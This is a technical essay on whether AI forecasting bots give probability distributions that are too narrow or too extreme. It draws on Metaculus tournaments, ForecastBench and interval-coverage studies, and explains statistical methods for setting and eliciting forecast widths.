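Bots also lose points through mistakes that have little to do with judging uncertainty, such as relying on stale data. In the last quarter of 2024, the top bot gave a 3% chance that Nvidia would end the year as the world's most valuable company. According to Metaculus, the bot's comments put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion when it was $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and gave a 72% chance. Nvidia did not finish first, so in this case the bot gained 124 points from its mistake.

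Unit errors are another cause. One bot maker told Metaculus in 2025 that their biggest loss came from getting the millions wrong on a numeric question. Metaculus also describes a units bug that made a leading open-source bot lose 80 points on one question. If the bot team lost that many points on one of 21 questions, its average would fall by 3.8 points, more than its lead in spring 2026.

Other bots misread the question, so their forecasts may be very confident and well reasoned but answer a different one. Some questions are about whether something will happen before a certain date, and only events after the question opens count. According to a Metaculus survey, one bot maker lost 90 points because the bot failed to assume that the event had not happened yet. Another maker's bot made a mistake on the same kind of question and lost almost twice as much as in its next-largest loss.

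Tournament scores can make bots look better than they are. Metaculus' software rejects numeric forecasts that put little or no probability inside the question's expected range, so, as Metaculus acknowledges, bots are not penalized for their very worst numeric forecasts. Some of those would have been narrow distributions in entirely the wrong place, the kind of overprecision that loses the most points.

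The other feature concerns quantities that must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month. Some bot makers put all the probability on spikes at the whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a porcupine distribution. If the spikes fill half the scale, the density at every possible outcome doubles, which adds 69 points to the score by the formula above but leaves the 90% interval about as wide as before. When Metaculus discovers this, it converts the question to a type where the spikes give no advantage.

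### Direct evidence about width

The simplest check would be to count how often outcomes fell inside the bots' 90% intervals. The 2025 and spring 2026 results give scores for numeric forecasts but not this count. Metaculus published the original forecasts from the second quarter of 2025, so a researcher could do the count for that quarter. The 20 or so shared questions per season are too few for a precise estimate, but adding the numeric questions that only bots answered would help.

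Until someone does this, the closest thing to direct evidence comes from bot makers' reviews of their own forecasts. After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus published advice from 37 of them. One wrote that many of their bot's mistakes came from lacking the latest value of a quantity or from "underestimating the variance". Underestimating the variance is overprecision, and lacking the latest value can lead to it, because a bot that treats old data as current won't allow for what has changed since.

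The same person tried to correct the numeric forecasts by increasing their standard deviations, then gave up because this hurt calibration in the tails. This may still be consistent with the first observation, because if a bot is too narrow only when its data are out of date, widening every forecast by the same factor will make the others too wide.

Another bot maker switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the tournament and blamed the poor results that followed on the model, which "turned out to be overconfident", but didn't say on which questions. Both reports are anecdotes without published figures, and Metaculus warns that many bot makers can't run careful comparisons.

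This model doesn't stand out in other evidence. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, Opus 4.6's intervals were too narrow, but GPT-5.4's coverage was less than two percentage points better. In a survey with 58 responses, Metaculus found essentially no correlation between using an Opus model and a bot's performance. Using GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation of any feature, at 0.42, but none of the survey's 33 correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

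Some bots fail to produce a valid distribution. A bot maker in the second quarter of 2025 told Metaculus that about 30% of individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, usually because the quantiles were not in increasing order. In one example, the list began at 27.9 and ended with a 90% quantile of 25.3. This can happen because a language model writes its quantiles as text, so the width of a bot's forecast can depend on how the surrounding software repairs or discards such answers.

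### Yes-or-no questions: too extreme or too timid?

Language models from 2023 often forecast about as well as random guessing and were often overconfident. In the first Metaculus tournament for bots, in the third quarter of 2024, the bots instead stayed closer to 50% than the professional forecasters, who were willing to go below 2% or above 90%. When the bot team gave events a probability of 29%, only 12% of them happened, according to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans*.

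The bots' probabilities were generally too high, so that last result doesn't mean that all their forecasts were too close to 50%. A probability that is too high is too close to 50% when it is below 50%, but too extreme when it is above. The bots' five worst results against the Pros came from forecasts that were too extreme, giving probabilities of 70% to 75% to events that didn't happen. The right correction was therefore to lower the bots' probabilities rather than to push them all away from 50%.

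The same bias appeared in sets of related questions. For example, Metaculus asked for the probabilities that the total value of all cryptocurrencies on a certain day would be above $1.5 trillion, above $2 trillion, and between those amounts. The last two probabilities should add up to the first. On questions like these, the bot team's sum was 24% too high on average, while the Pros' was only 2% too high.

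Metaculus later described these bots as underconfident. That is fair for their low probabilities, and most questions resolve as "no", but it leaves out the overprecision in their high probabilities.

In the last quarter of 2024, the bot team consisted of a single bot, pgodzinai, which was far ahead of the others. Its forecasts too were less extreme than the Pros' forecasts. The lowest fifth averaged 7%, compared with 2% for the Pros, and the highest fifth averaged 76%, compared with 87%. Metaculus nevertheless found both the bot and the Pros well calibrated.

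The bot's forecasts were less extreme because it had less information. The Pros' average probability was 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, while the bot's was only 26 points higher. If the bot had made forecasts as extreme as the Pros' without their information, it would have been overprecise. To show that a forecaster's 7% forecasts are too timid, we need to know that those events happened less than 7% of the time, not just that another forecaster gave them 2%.

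A calibration check on so few questions can detect only large errors. Each fifth contained about 20 forecasts, so even if the bot's 76% was right, the share that came true would have a standard error of almost 10 percentage points.

Metaculus also looked at the five questions where pgodzinai did worst against the Pros. The bot had given all five events 23% or less, and all of them happened. If the bot's probabilities had been right, Metaculus notes, this would occur less than one time in a thousand. That sounds damning, but Metaculus picked these questions because the bot had done badly on them. The same calculation makes the Pros look just as bad. On the bot's five best questions, the Pros gave probabilities of 62%, 75%, 72%, 80% and 91% to events that did not happen. If the Pros had been right, the chance of five such failures was

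$$0.38 \times 0.25 \times 0.28 \times 0.20 \times 0.09 \approx 0.0005,$$

or about one in 2,000.

#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Metaculus later recalibrated the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 with Platt scaling, a method that fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes. This improved the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the adjusted probabilities were calibrated, the improvement equals the average squared adjustment, so a typical adjustment was about √0.016, or 13 percentage points.

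That is a large correction, but we can't tell from the improvement in the score whether it pulled extreme probabilities towards 50%, pushed those too close to 50% further away, or lowered all of them. One bot maker in the second quarter of 2025 described a bias towards "yes" as a major issue in the previous tournament, which suggests that at least some bots still had the problem seen in 2024.

The bots' results on yes-or-no questions then improved from −14.8 to −2.51. Part of the improvement could come from the questions, because a bot that leans towards "yes" loses less when more questions resolve that way. Among all the yes-or-no questions for bots, 20% resolved as "yes" in the second quarter of 2025 and 33% in spring 2026.

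Metaculus found that the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of questions in spring 2026, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This would happen if the Pros were still the more extreme forecasters. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, the Pros say 95% and the bots say 85%. When the event happens, the Pros win by 11 points. When it doesn't, the bots win by 110. The Pros would win nine questions out of ten, but the bots would average 1 point more per question. Other patterns could produce the same result, and the 64% also includes numeric and multiple-choice questions, so this is only weak further evidence that the bots remained less extreme.

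A bot can also be underconfident on most questions and far too confident on a few. For example, a usually underconfident bot might misread a question and forecast 99%. A single error like this could lose the bot more points than months of slightly underconfident forecasts, but it would barely show on a calibration curve that groups forecasts into fifths. To protect against occasional overconfidence, the maker of TomL2bot limited how high or low its probabilities could go, and many other bot makers now do the same.

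#### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a larger test with only yes-or-no questions. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program generates the rest from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The human benchmark is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

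In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

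These results show that the best systems are accurate, but not whether their probabilities are too extreme. ForecastBench is based on the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast equally for being too extreme or too cautious by the same amount. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 99% while another says 81%. Compared with a forecast of 90%, both lose 0.0081 on the Brier score in expectation. On the log scale that Metaculus uses, the first loses 14.4 points and the second 3.1. A system that is too extreme near 0% and 100% could therefore match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still do poorly in a Metaculus tournament.

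The ForecastBench results on market questions may also reflect the market's calibration. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, argues that no entrant had clearly beaten the market price it received with the question. A system that copies the price will be about as calibrated as the market, whether or not its model can judge its own uncertainty. Each market question also counts about nine times as much as a data-series question in the superforecasters' overall score, which gives equal total weight to the 57 market questions and the 521 data-series questions.

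There is thus no good evidence that current models are generally too extreme or too timid on yes-or-no questions about the future. The bots of 2024 gave probabilities that were too high, which made most of them too timid, and the best bot at the end of that year was roughly calibrated. The forecasts from early 2025 needed a sizeable correction, but its direction is unknown. For the models of 2026, the evidence is one bot maker's complaint about Opus 4.6 and a pattern of wins that points the other way. To judge whether to trust a model's 95%, a user needs a calibration curve for that model on similar questions.

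### Comparing the tournaments with the interval tests

In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, every model's intervals were too narrow, yet in spring 2026 the bot team did at least as well as the Pros on numeric questions. These results are compatible because the Pros could also have been overprecise, as the economists in the Philadelphia survey were at long horizons, and the bot team could match overprecise forecasters without having calibrated intervals. The bot team also had an advantage over the single models in the interval test, because it averaged ten distributions, which makes the result wider.

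The tournament is also too small to detect overprecision of the size found for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals should have been about 1.3 times as wide. If errors are normal, this would lower its score by about 9 points per question relative to a calibrated forecaster with the same information. The rough margin of error for the spring numeric score is 8 points in each direction. For DeepSeek v3.2, which had the lowest coverage, the loss would be about 65 points, large enough to detect even with 21 questions. The spring result therefore makes it unlikely that the team's combined forecasts were as overprecise as DeepSeek's, unless the Pros' forecasts were nearly as overprecise or the bots had much better information.

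Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot with more reasoning did better in all eight. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with high effort and 4.6 without it. Yet Qin and Andriushchenko found that effort had almost no effect on the coverage of GPT-5.1's intervals. The findings probably differ because more than two-thirds of the tournament questions were not numeric. Even on a numeric question, a model can gain points by improving its central estimate while its interval stays too narrow for the errors that remain. Tournament results on effort have also varied, and in the second quarter of 2025 Metaculus found that o3 did worse with high effort than with its normal setting.

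The tournaments have two advantages over the interval tests. The bots forecast before anyone knows the outcomes, so they can't find an answer in an old article, as a model could for some of Qin and Andriushchenko's questions. The results also include most of the unit errors, software failures and misread questions that a user of a complete system would face. Tournament results are therefore a better guide to whether a bot can replace a human forecaster, but coverage is more useful for deciding how much to widen the bot's intervals.

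A test could combine these advantages by collecting quantiles from many systems on many future outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add such questions to ForecastBench in fall 2026.

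## How to work out the width that the evidence supports

Coverage figures and tournament scores judge forecasts after the outcomes are in. Someone who has to issue a forecast today needs a width for a single question, before there is anything to count. They can build it up from past errors:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from.
2. Measure how far forecasts in that class missed at the same horizon (the time between forecast and outcome).
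3. Widen the interval, because a limited number of past errors gives only a rough idea of the typical error.
4. Widen it again for the chance that the process will change.
5. Narrow it only for kinds of evidence that have reduced errors before.

Central banks already use the first two steps. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the benchmark used by the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, which is the average root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) of various private and government forecasters over the past twenty years. Reifschneider and Tulip reason that if most past outcomes fell within a certain band around the predictions, a forecaster might expect future outcomes to stay about as close.

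Reliable past errors are harder to get from a language model, because if it is asked to "forecast" last year's oil price, that price may be in its training data. The forecaster can instead use the errors of published forecasts, or of a simple rule such as "next month's price will equal this month's". Strictly, those errors give the right width only for a forecast with the same centre as the published forecast or the rule. If the model moves the centre, the forecaster needs a record showing that its moves improve accuracy.

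### Variance within and between scenarios

Suppose the outcome Y depends on which of several scenarios S comes true. Each scenario has its own mean m<sub>S</sub> and variance v<sub>S</sub>, and the overall mean is m. The distance from the outcome to the overall mean has two parts:

$$Y - m = (Y - m_S) + (m_S - m).$$

Now square both sides and take the average. The cross term, 2(Y − m<sub>S</sub>)(m<sub>S</sub> − m), averages zero, because within any one scenario the outcome is on average neither above nor below that scenario's mean. This leaves

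$$\text{Var}(Y) = E[v_S] + \text{Var}(m_S),$$

the average variance within scenarios plus the variance between their means.

In a forecast of the silver deficit, there might be an 80% chance that industrial demand holds up, which would give a deficit of 135 million ounces with a standard deviation of 15 million, and a 20% chance of a recession, which would give 85 million with a standard deviation of 20 million. The variance within scenarios is 0.8 × 15² + 0.2 × 20² = 260. The variance between them is 0.8 × 0.2 × 50² = 400, so most of the variance comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. The total standard deviation is √660, or about 26 million ounces, compared with 15 million for a forecaster who considers only the more likely scenario.

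The variance gives the right amount of uncertainty here but doesn't capture the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with this mean and variance has a 90% interval from 83 to 167 million ounces. In the mixture of the two scenarios, 5% of the probability is below about 72 million and 5% is above about 158 million. The two intervals are almost equally wide, but the normal one is roughly ten million ounces too high. When scenarios have very different means, reading the quantiles directly off the mixture is better.

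### Allowing for a small sample

Suppose a forecaster has twelve independent errors from past forecasts of the oil price one month ahead, with a sample standard deviation of $4 a barrel. The obvious 90% interval reaches 1.645 × 4, or about $6.60, to each side of the forecast. That width would be right if the true standard deviation were exactly $4 and the forecaster knew the mean error of such forecasts exactly, but twelve errors give only estimates of both.

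The unknown average error works like a set of scenarios. Within each one, the next error varies around the average with variance σ². The average of n past errors is itself off by an amount with variance σ²/n. Adding the two gives a total variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 1/n). With twelve errors this is only 1.04.

The uncertainty about σ matters more. Twelve errors may happen to lie unusually close together, and the forecaster can't tell. Student's t distribution allows for this. It has fatter tails than the normal, and they get fatter as the sample gets smaller. For normal errors, with s for the sample standard deviation, the 90% half-width is

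$$t_{0.95,\,n-1} \times s \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}} = 1.796 \times 4 \times 1.041 \approx 7.5.$$

The plain interval of 6.6 would cover about 86% of outcomes instead of 90%. This is a small loss, but it grows quickly with fewer errors or a higher nominal level:

| Number of past errors (deviation 4) | 90% half-width | 99% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 45.8 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 14.8 |
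| 12 | 7.5 | 12.9 |
| 30 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Deviation known exactly | 6.6 | 10.3 |

A 99% interval based on three past cases is so wide that it is barely informative. That width is appropriate, because three cases provide very little evidence about one-in-a-hundred events.

The errors also have to be independent. Year-ahead forecasts issued in twelve consecutive months cover overlapping periods, so their twelve errors count as far fewer than twelve independent ones.

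### The chance that the process changes

Past forecast errors reflect only the conditions in which they occurred. When the Federal Reserve's committee began publishing its uncertainty assessments in November 2007, the previous twenty years included nothing like the financial crisis of the following year.

To see what this does to the width, set the small-sample problem aside and suppose that the deviation is exactly $4 in normal times. Add a 10% chance of a turbulent regime, perhaps a war in an oil-producing region, in which the deviation is $12. The centre stays the same. The half-width h for a given nominal level then solves

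$$0.9 \times 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\tfrac{h}{4}\right)\right] + 0.1 \times 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\tfrac{h}{12}\right)\right] = 1 - \text{level}.$$

| Nominal level | Half-width with no regime change | With a 10% chance of turbulence | One normal with the same total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 95% | 7.8 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| 99% | 10.3 | 19.7 | 13.8 |

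The 90% half-width barely changes, but the 99% half-width nearly doubles. Errors above $19 almost never happen in normal times, so nearly all of them come from the turbulent regime. That regime has a 10% chance of occurring, so 10% of its errors must fall outside the interval for 1% of all errors to do so. The 99% half-width is therefore the turbulent regime's 90% half-width, 1.645 × 12.

The last column shows why raising the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem. A single normal distribution with the correct variance is too wide in the middle and too narrow in the tails, so its "99%" interval would miss about 2.5% of the time. A forecaster who reports only a 90% interval therefore needs only a rough estimate of regime changes, but the width of a 99% interval depends mostly on the forecaster's opinion about them.

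The 10% usually comes from a longer history than the errors themselves, such as how many years since 1970 had an oil shock. A record with no such event doesn't justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rough estimate, gives an event that has not happened in n tries a probability of 1/(n + 2), which is 7% after twelve tries. One maker of a tournament bot handled the problem more crudely by telling the model to assume that 2026 would be more chaotic than the previous two decades, but nobody measured whether this helped.

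### How the width grows with the horizon

Sometimes there are past errors at one month but the question is about next year. If the price follows a random walk, each month adds a new, independent change to the last price. The variances of the changes add up, so after h months

$$\sigma_h = \sigma_1\sqrt{h}.$$

The width grows with the square root of the horizon, so a standard deviation of $4 at one month becomes $13.90 at twelve months, and the 90% half-width grows from $6.60 to $22.80.

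This rule is a sensible default for prices in liquid markets, where traders would exploit a predictable change and so remove it. Elsewhere it can make a forecast much too wide or much too narrow. The table compares it with two processes that have nearly the same error at one month. In the second column, the quantity drifts back to a normal level, with 80% of any gap remaining after each month. In the third, it follows a random walk with a trend, and the forecaster's uncertainty about that trend has a standard deviation of 1 a month.

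| Months ahead | Random walk | Drifts back to normal | Uncertain trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| 36 | 24.0 | 6.7 | 43.3 |

For a quantity like a city's rainfall or a hospital's monthly admissions, the square-root rule soon gives intervals that are far too wide. When the trend is uncertain, the rule gives intervals that are too narrow, because an error in the trend adds to the forecast error every month, making it grow in proportion to h rather than √h. The problem is worse for epidemics and hyperinflation, where an error in the growth rate compounds. The economists in the Philadelphia survey were about right at short horizons and overconfident about growth at long ones, as we would expect if they widened their intervals too slowly.

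The width also depends on when scheduled events fall. If a court will rule on a tariff in March, most of the uncertainty comes from that one day, so a forecast for April should be much wider than one for February. The forecaster has to check which quantity to forecast, too. Under the same random walk, the average oil price over the coming year has a standard deviation of about $8, compared with $13.90 for the price at the end of the year, because prices in the early months are unlikely to move far from today's.

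### When evidence should narrow a forecast

After setting a width from past errors, a forecaster reads the news. Most of it should change the width very little. If a piece of evidence has a correlation of r with the errors of forecasts made without it, the best (linear) use of it leaves a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

Evidence that has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome justifies an interval only 5% narrower, and a correlation of 0.5 justifies one 13% narrower. Halving the width requires a correlation of 0.87, and few news articles are that informative about the next year.

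Repeated evidence is worth even less. If k estimates have equally variable errors with correlation ρ between each pair, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. They are worth as much as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. (This is the formula that reduced 1,000 correlated test questions to about 208.) Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for normal errors, and found that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly.

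| Correlation between errors | 3 estimates are worth | 10 estimates are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an analyst's estimates of the silver deficit have a standard deviation of 20 million ounces, so a 90% interval extends 33 million ounces on either side of the estimate. Averaging the estimates of ten independent analysts of the same quality would reduce that half-width to about 10 million ounces, but ten articles quoting the same analyst would leave it at 33 million. A forecaster who counts those articles as ten independent estimates will give an interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

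#### Whether language models count copies

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this with yes-or-no puzzles that have an exact answer. Two sources each issue three reports, each report is right 65% of the time, and the prompt states how strongly reports from the same source depend on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3 independent reports when there is no dependence, 1.70 at a dependence level of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 when they are pure copies. Starting from 50%, the correct probability after three agreeing reports is 86%, 74%, 69% and 65% respectively.

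Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol used almost exactly these weights. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level. It gave three pure copies a weight of about 2.9, which turns a 65% probability into 86%. GPT-6 Luna undercounted and stayed too close to the starting probability.

A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. In this experiment, the instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies and worsened them when the reports were independent. It also worsened Opus's and Sol's answers on independent reports, because both models followed it and so discarded good evidence. Luna's answers on the independent reports moved slightly closer to the correct probabilities, although they matched the rule in only 22% of cases. The effect therefore depends on the model as well as the material, so a forecaster should compare a model's answers with and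 without the instruction on questions with known outcomes before adopting it.

Real articles don't come labeled with how much they depend on one another. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted the claims 6% of the time after one report and 71% of the time after three reprints of it. For phi4, the figures were 21% and 90%. Both are small models, but Gemini Pro was also more likely to accept such claims after three copies. Gemini Flash accepted them 93% of the time after a single report, which is a separate problem from overcounting copies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports signs that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of source dependence.

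Partial overlap is harder to handle than copying. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on different medical publications from the same clinical trial and found that the models gave them too much weight. A model can recognize that two papers share a trial and still count them twice. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends linking such papers while keeping the useful information from each. A forecaster can likewise group articles by their original source before judging how much they add.

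#### When news should widen the forecast

Some news makes the future less certain. If a report of troop movements raises the chance of the turbulent oil regime from 10% to 50%, the half-width of the 90% interval should double, from 7.7 to 15.4, even if the report is perfectly reliable and the forecaster's best guess doesn't change.

Conflicting estimates should usually widen a forecast. Suppose two sources estimate a quantity at 100 and 160, each with a claimed standard deviation of 10. The standard formula for combining normal estimates gives a 90% interval from 118 to 142, which excludes both estimates. The interval would be just as wide if the sources agreed exactly. But a gap of 60 is more than four times the typical gap those standard deviations imply, so at least one source is probably much less accurate than its standard deviation implies, or the two are measuring different things.

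### Systems that set the width outside the model

Several forecasting systems use a language model for the reading and ordinary code for the arithmetic. This is sensible because current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialized forecasting models, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026).

LEAP, the system that Chen and colleagues built, goes furthest in taking the width away from the model. For a numerical question it starts with a normal distribution based on past data, if there are any. The model then reads each piece of evidence separately, without seeing the others, and extracts the value that the evidence implies. It also labels the evidence. Fixed code turns the labels into a standard deviation, as a share of the quantity's size, by multiplying a series of factors:

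| Label | Strong evidence | Factor | Weak evidence | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The quantity itself | 0.08 | A related quantity | 0.18 |
| Form | One value | 0.85 | A range | 1.00 |
| Quality of source | Top tier | 0.80 | Third tier | 1.15 |
| Strength | Strong | 0.85 | Weak | 1.20 |
| Reliability | High | 0.85 | Low | 1.15 |
| Match to the question | Exact | 0.90 | Partial | 1.05 |
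| Age | Up to 7 days | 0.80 | (direct figures only) | – |
| Resulting deviation | | 3% (the minimum) | | 30% |

For a silver deficit of about 135 million ounces, the strong evidence would get a standard deviation of 4 million ounces and the weak evidence 40 million. Code then keeps only one item from each group that shares a source and combines the remaining items by adding their precisions (one divided by the variance).

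On 60 test tasks, LEAP cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18.4 to 8.8 percentage points, compared with a single model call that read all the evidence at once. LEAP's gap was 15.8 points without the grouping by source and 21.3 points without the starting distribution, which is worse than the single call. Giving the single call the same starting distribution reduced its gap to 15.1 points, so a decent base rate accounts for about a third of the improvement.

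These figures come from questions with fixed answer options. Only 52 of the 347 tasks in the full benchmark ask for a number, and Chen and colleagues report no interval coverage for them. The factors in the table are also fixed values that were chosen, not estimated from past errors. A daily share price and an annual mining figure with the same labels get the same percentage deviation, although one may vary ten times as much as the other.

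A worked example in the paper, a forecast of Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026, shows how the width can go wrong. The starting distribution, based on the last seven daily highs, was centred on $250.74 with a standard deviation of $7.52. That is exactly 3% of the centre, so it looks more like a preset percentage than a measured spread. The first piece of evidence was the previous day's high, also $250.74. It repeated information already in the starting distribution, yet it supplied a fifth of the final precision. Leaving it out would have given a final standard deviation of $6.40 instead of $5.70.

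The answer was $249.41. LEAP's 80% interval ran from about $243 to $257, and the single call's ran from $245.50 to $253.50, so both contained the answer and the single call's was sharper. We can't judge from one case which width was better justified.

LEAP also discards any evidence more than four standard deviations from the starting centre. Here this correctly removed an analyst's target price of $190, which was not an estimate of the next day's high, but it would also have removed a true report that the shares had dropped 13% overnight. And because LEAP only adds precisions together, no evidence can make its numerical forecast wider, so it can't represent the effect of the troop movements or the two conflicting sources.

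#### Anchoring on a base rate

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, tells them to find the base rate for a reference class before they look at specifics, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story doesn't dominate. The maker of one Metaculus bot enforces this in code: the bot looks up a base rate before the model sees any news, and the model can then adjust it only within a hard limit. The maker called this the biggest improvement to the bot, but gave no figures.

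If the limit is a factor of three in the odds, a forecast that starts from a base rate of 10% can go no lower than 3.6% and no higher than 25%. This keeps the bot from forecasting 80% on thin evidence, but it also holds the forecast to 25% when the company has already announced the merger. A limit works better if the bot can lift it for evidence that practically settles the question.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, use checks instead of a limit. Their system, AuditForecast, handles only yes-or-no questions. It picks a statistical model, looks up the inputs and computes a base probability. It then multiplies the odds by a factor for each relevant development that the statistical model leaves out. It checks whether the base probability already includes the development and whether two developments have the same cause. For example, if the base is 30%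 and two headlines each have a factor of 1.5, the result is 49% if they are independent, but 39% if they have the same cause and count only once.

Many of the questions ask whether a price will end above some threshold, so the base probability comes from a predictive distribution whose width depends on measured volatility or option prices. On 369 threshold questions, the base probability alone had a Brier score of 0.098, compared with 0.124 for two specialized time-series models. Adding the news adjustments improved the score only to 0.094, so most of the accuracy came from getting the distribution right before reading the news.

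Cao and colleagues also had an AI judge compare the adjustments for share prices with what happened later. The judge found 73% of them to be in the right direction, but too large much more often than too small. Hindsight may have biased the judge, since a reasonable adjustment looks excessive when the price goes the other way. The result still supports some limit on adjustments. Dropping either check made the forecasts slightly worse, but the comparison covered only 37 events, too few to be sure.

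### What a model's knowledge is worth

When a model gives a distribution from memory, there are no past errors from which to set the width. Instead, we can ask how many real observations would give an equally good estimate. Renda and colleagues compared models with estimates from 5, 10, 20 and 30 randomly drawn records to see how many it took to do better than the model. On health questions, o4-mini's central estimate beat the estimate from ten records more often than not, but lost to the one from twenty. On salaries, it lost even to the estimate from five.

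You can check a forecast's width by working out how many observations it implies. An average of n observations has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between individuals. Suppose patients' weights have a standard deviation of 20 kilograms, and a model's forecast of their average weight has a standard deviation of 2. That width implies the precision of (20/2)² = 100 observations. If the model's estimates on similar questions are only as accurate as an average of ten observations, the standard deviation should be 20/√10, or 6.3, which makes the interval about three times as wide. For the weight of one new patient, the earlier factor applies, and the standard deviation is 20 × √(1 + 1/10), or 21, so uncertainty about the average adds only about 1 kilogram.

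### The choice of reference class

Everything so far depends on the first step, and the data don't determine which cases are "similar". A forecast of the silver deficit can be classed with other silver forecasts, with forecasts for all metals, or with forecasts made during a boom in solar panels, and each class has its own typical error. A critic can fairly object that the procedure moves the judgment from choosing the width to choosing the class, and that the formula makes this judgment harder to see.

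Soll and colleagues still recommend reference classes, such as the failure rate of similar firms when valuing a startup. But they acknowledge that the base rate itself can be uncertain. A doctor who looks up complication rates, for example, may find few studies or contradictory ones.

The small-sample formula partly settles how narrowly to define the class, because it widens the interval when there are few cases. Five close matches with a standard deviation of 4 give a 90% half-width of 9.3, while thirty looser matches with a standard deviation of 5 give 8.6. The narrower class has smaller errors but supports a wider interval, so narrowing the class to the most flattering cases does not necessarily justify a sharper forecast.

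When two reference classes are equally defensible, the forecaster can treat them as scenarios, so that the width includes the disagreement between them. Suppose one class gives a standard deviation of 12 and the other 20, and their centres are 20 apart. With equal weights, the average variance within the classes is 272 and the variance between them is 100. The total variance is therefore 372, which is a standard deviation of about 19.

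The choice may also matter less than it seems. In the share-price forecasts that Cao and colleagues examined, the system nearly always used the same kind of statistical model but took its volatility from option prices, past prices or a mixture of the two. All three versions had better Brier scores than the market's own prices. But shares have long records and several good measures of volatility. For the first use of a new technology or the collapse of a particular government, the candidate classes may give widths that differ by a factor of five, and there is no formula for choosing between them.

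Writing down the reference class before computing the width prevents the forecaster from trying several classes and keeping the one that gives the narrowest interval. It also lets someone else recompute the forecast with a different class. If the forecaster uses the same kind of class for many questions, the outcomes will eventually show whether the intervals were too narrow.

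## How to ask a model for a distribution

A forecaster can use past errors to set the width of a forecast, but the model may also contain information about the range of possible outcomes. To use it, the forecaster has to ask the model for a distribution, and the format of the question can change the answer. The table shows six formats for asking about the silver deficit, in millions of ounces.

| Format | What the model returns | What the software has to add |
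|---|---|---|
| Interval at a stated level | 90%: 105 to 165 | The shape inside and outside the interval |
| Percentiles | Five to nine values | A curve between the values, and both tails |
| Mean and standard deviation | 135 and 18 | A type of distribution, such as the normal |
| Bins | A probability for each range of values | The shape within each bin, and an end for open bins |
| Repeated sampling | One number per run, over many runs | Quantiles of the numbers, and the tails beyond them |
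| Token probabilities | One number, plus the probabilities of its alternatives | A rule that turns tokens into numbers |

### Intervals, percentiles and standard deviations

An interval is the easiest format to check, but it doesn't show which values inside it are most likely or how far outside it the true value might fall. The prompt should state the confidence level, because coverage fell when Qin and Andriushchenko left it out. Epstein and colleagues told models to give the same power of ten for both bounds if it held at least the requested share of the probability. That instruction suits a question about orders of magnitude, but it also makes it easy for an overprecise model to give an interval with no width.

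A list of percentiles can describe a lopsided distribution. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 eight similar examples and asked it for nine percentiles, from 10% to 90%. The model tended to set the high percentiles too low, so its distributions were too narrow and had poor coverage. A skill score based on the CRPS didn't reveal this, because the CRPS penalizes overly narrow forecasts only lightly. Sonnet 4 scored 0.33 and a small fine-tuned model scored 0.30 (higher is better).

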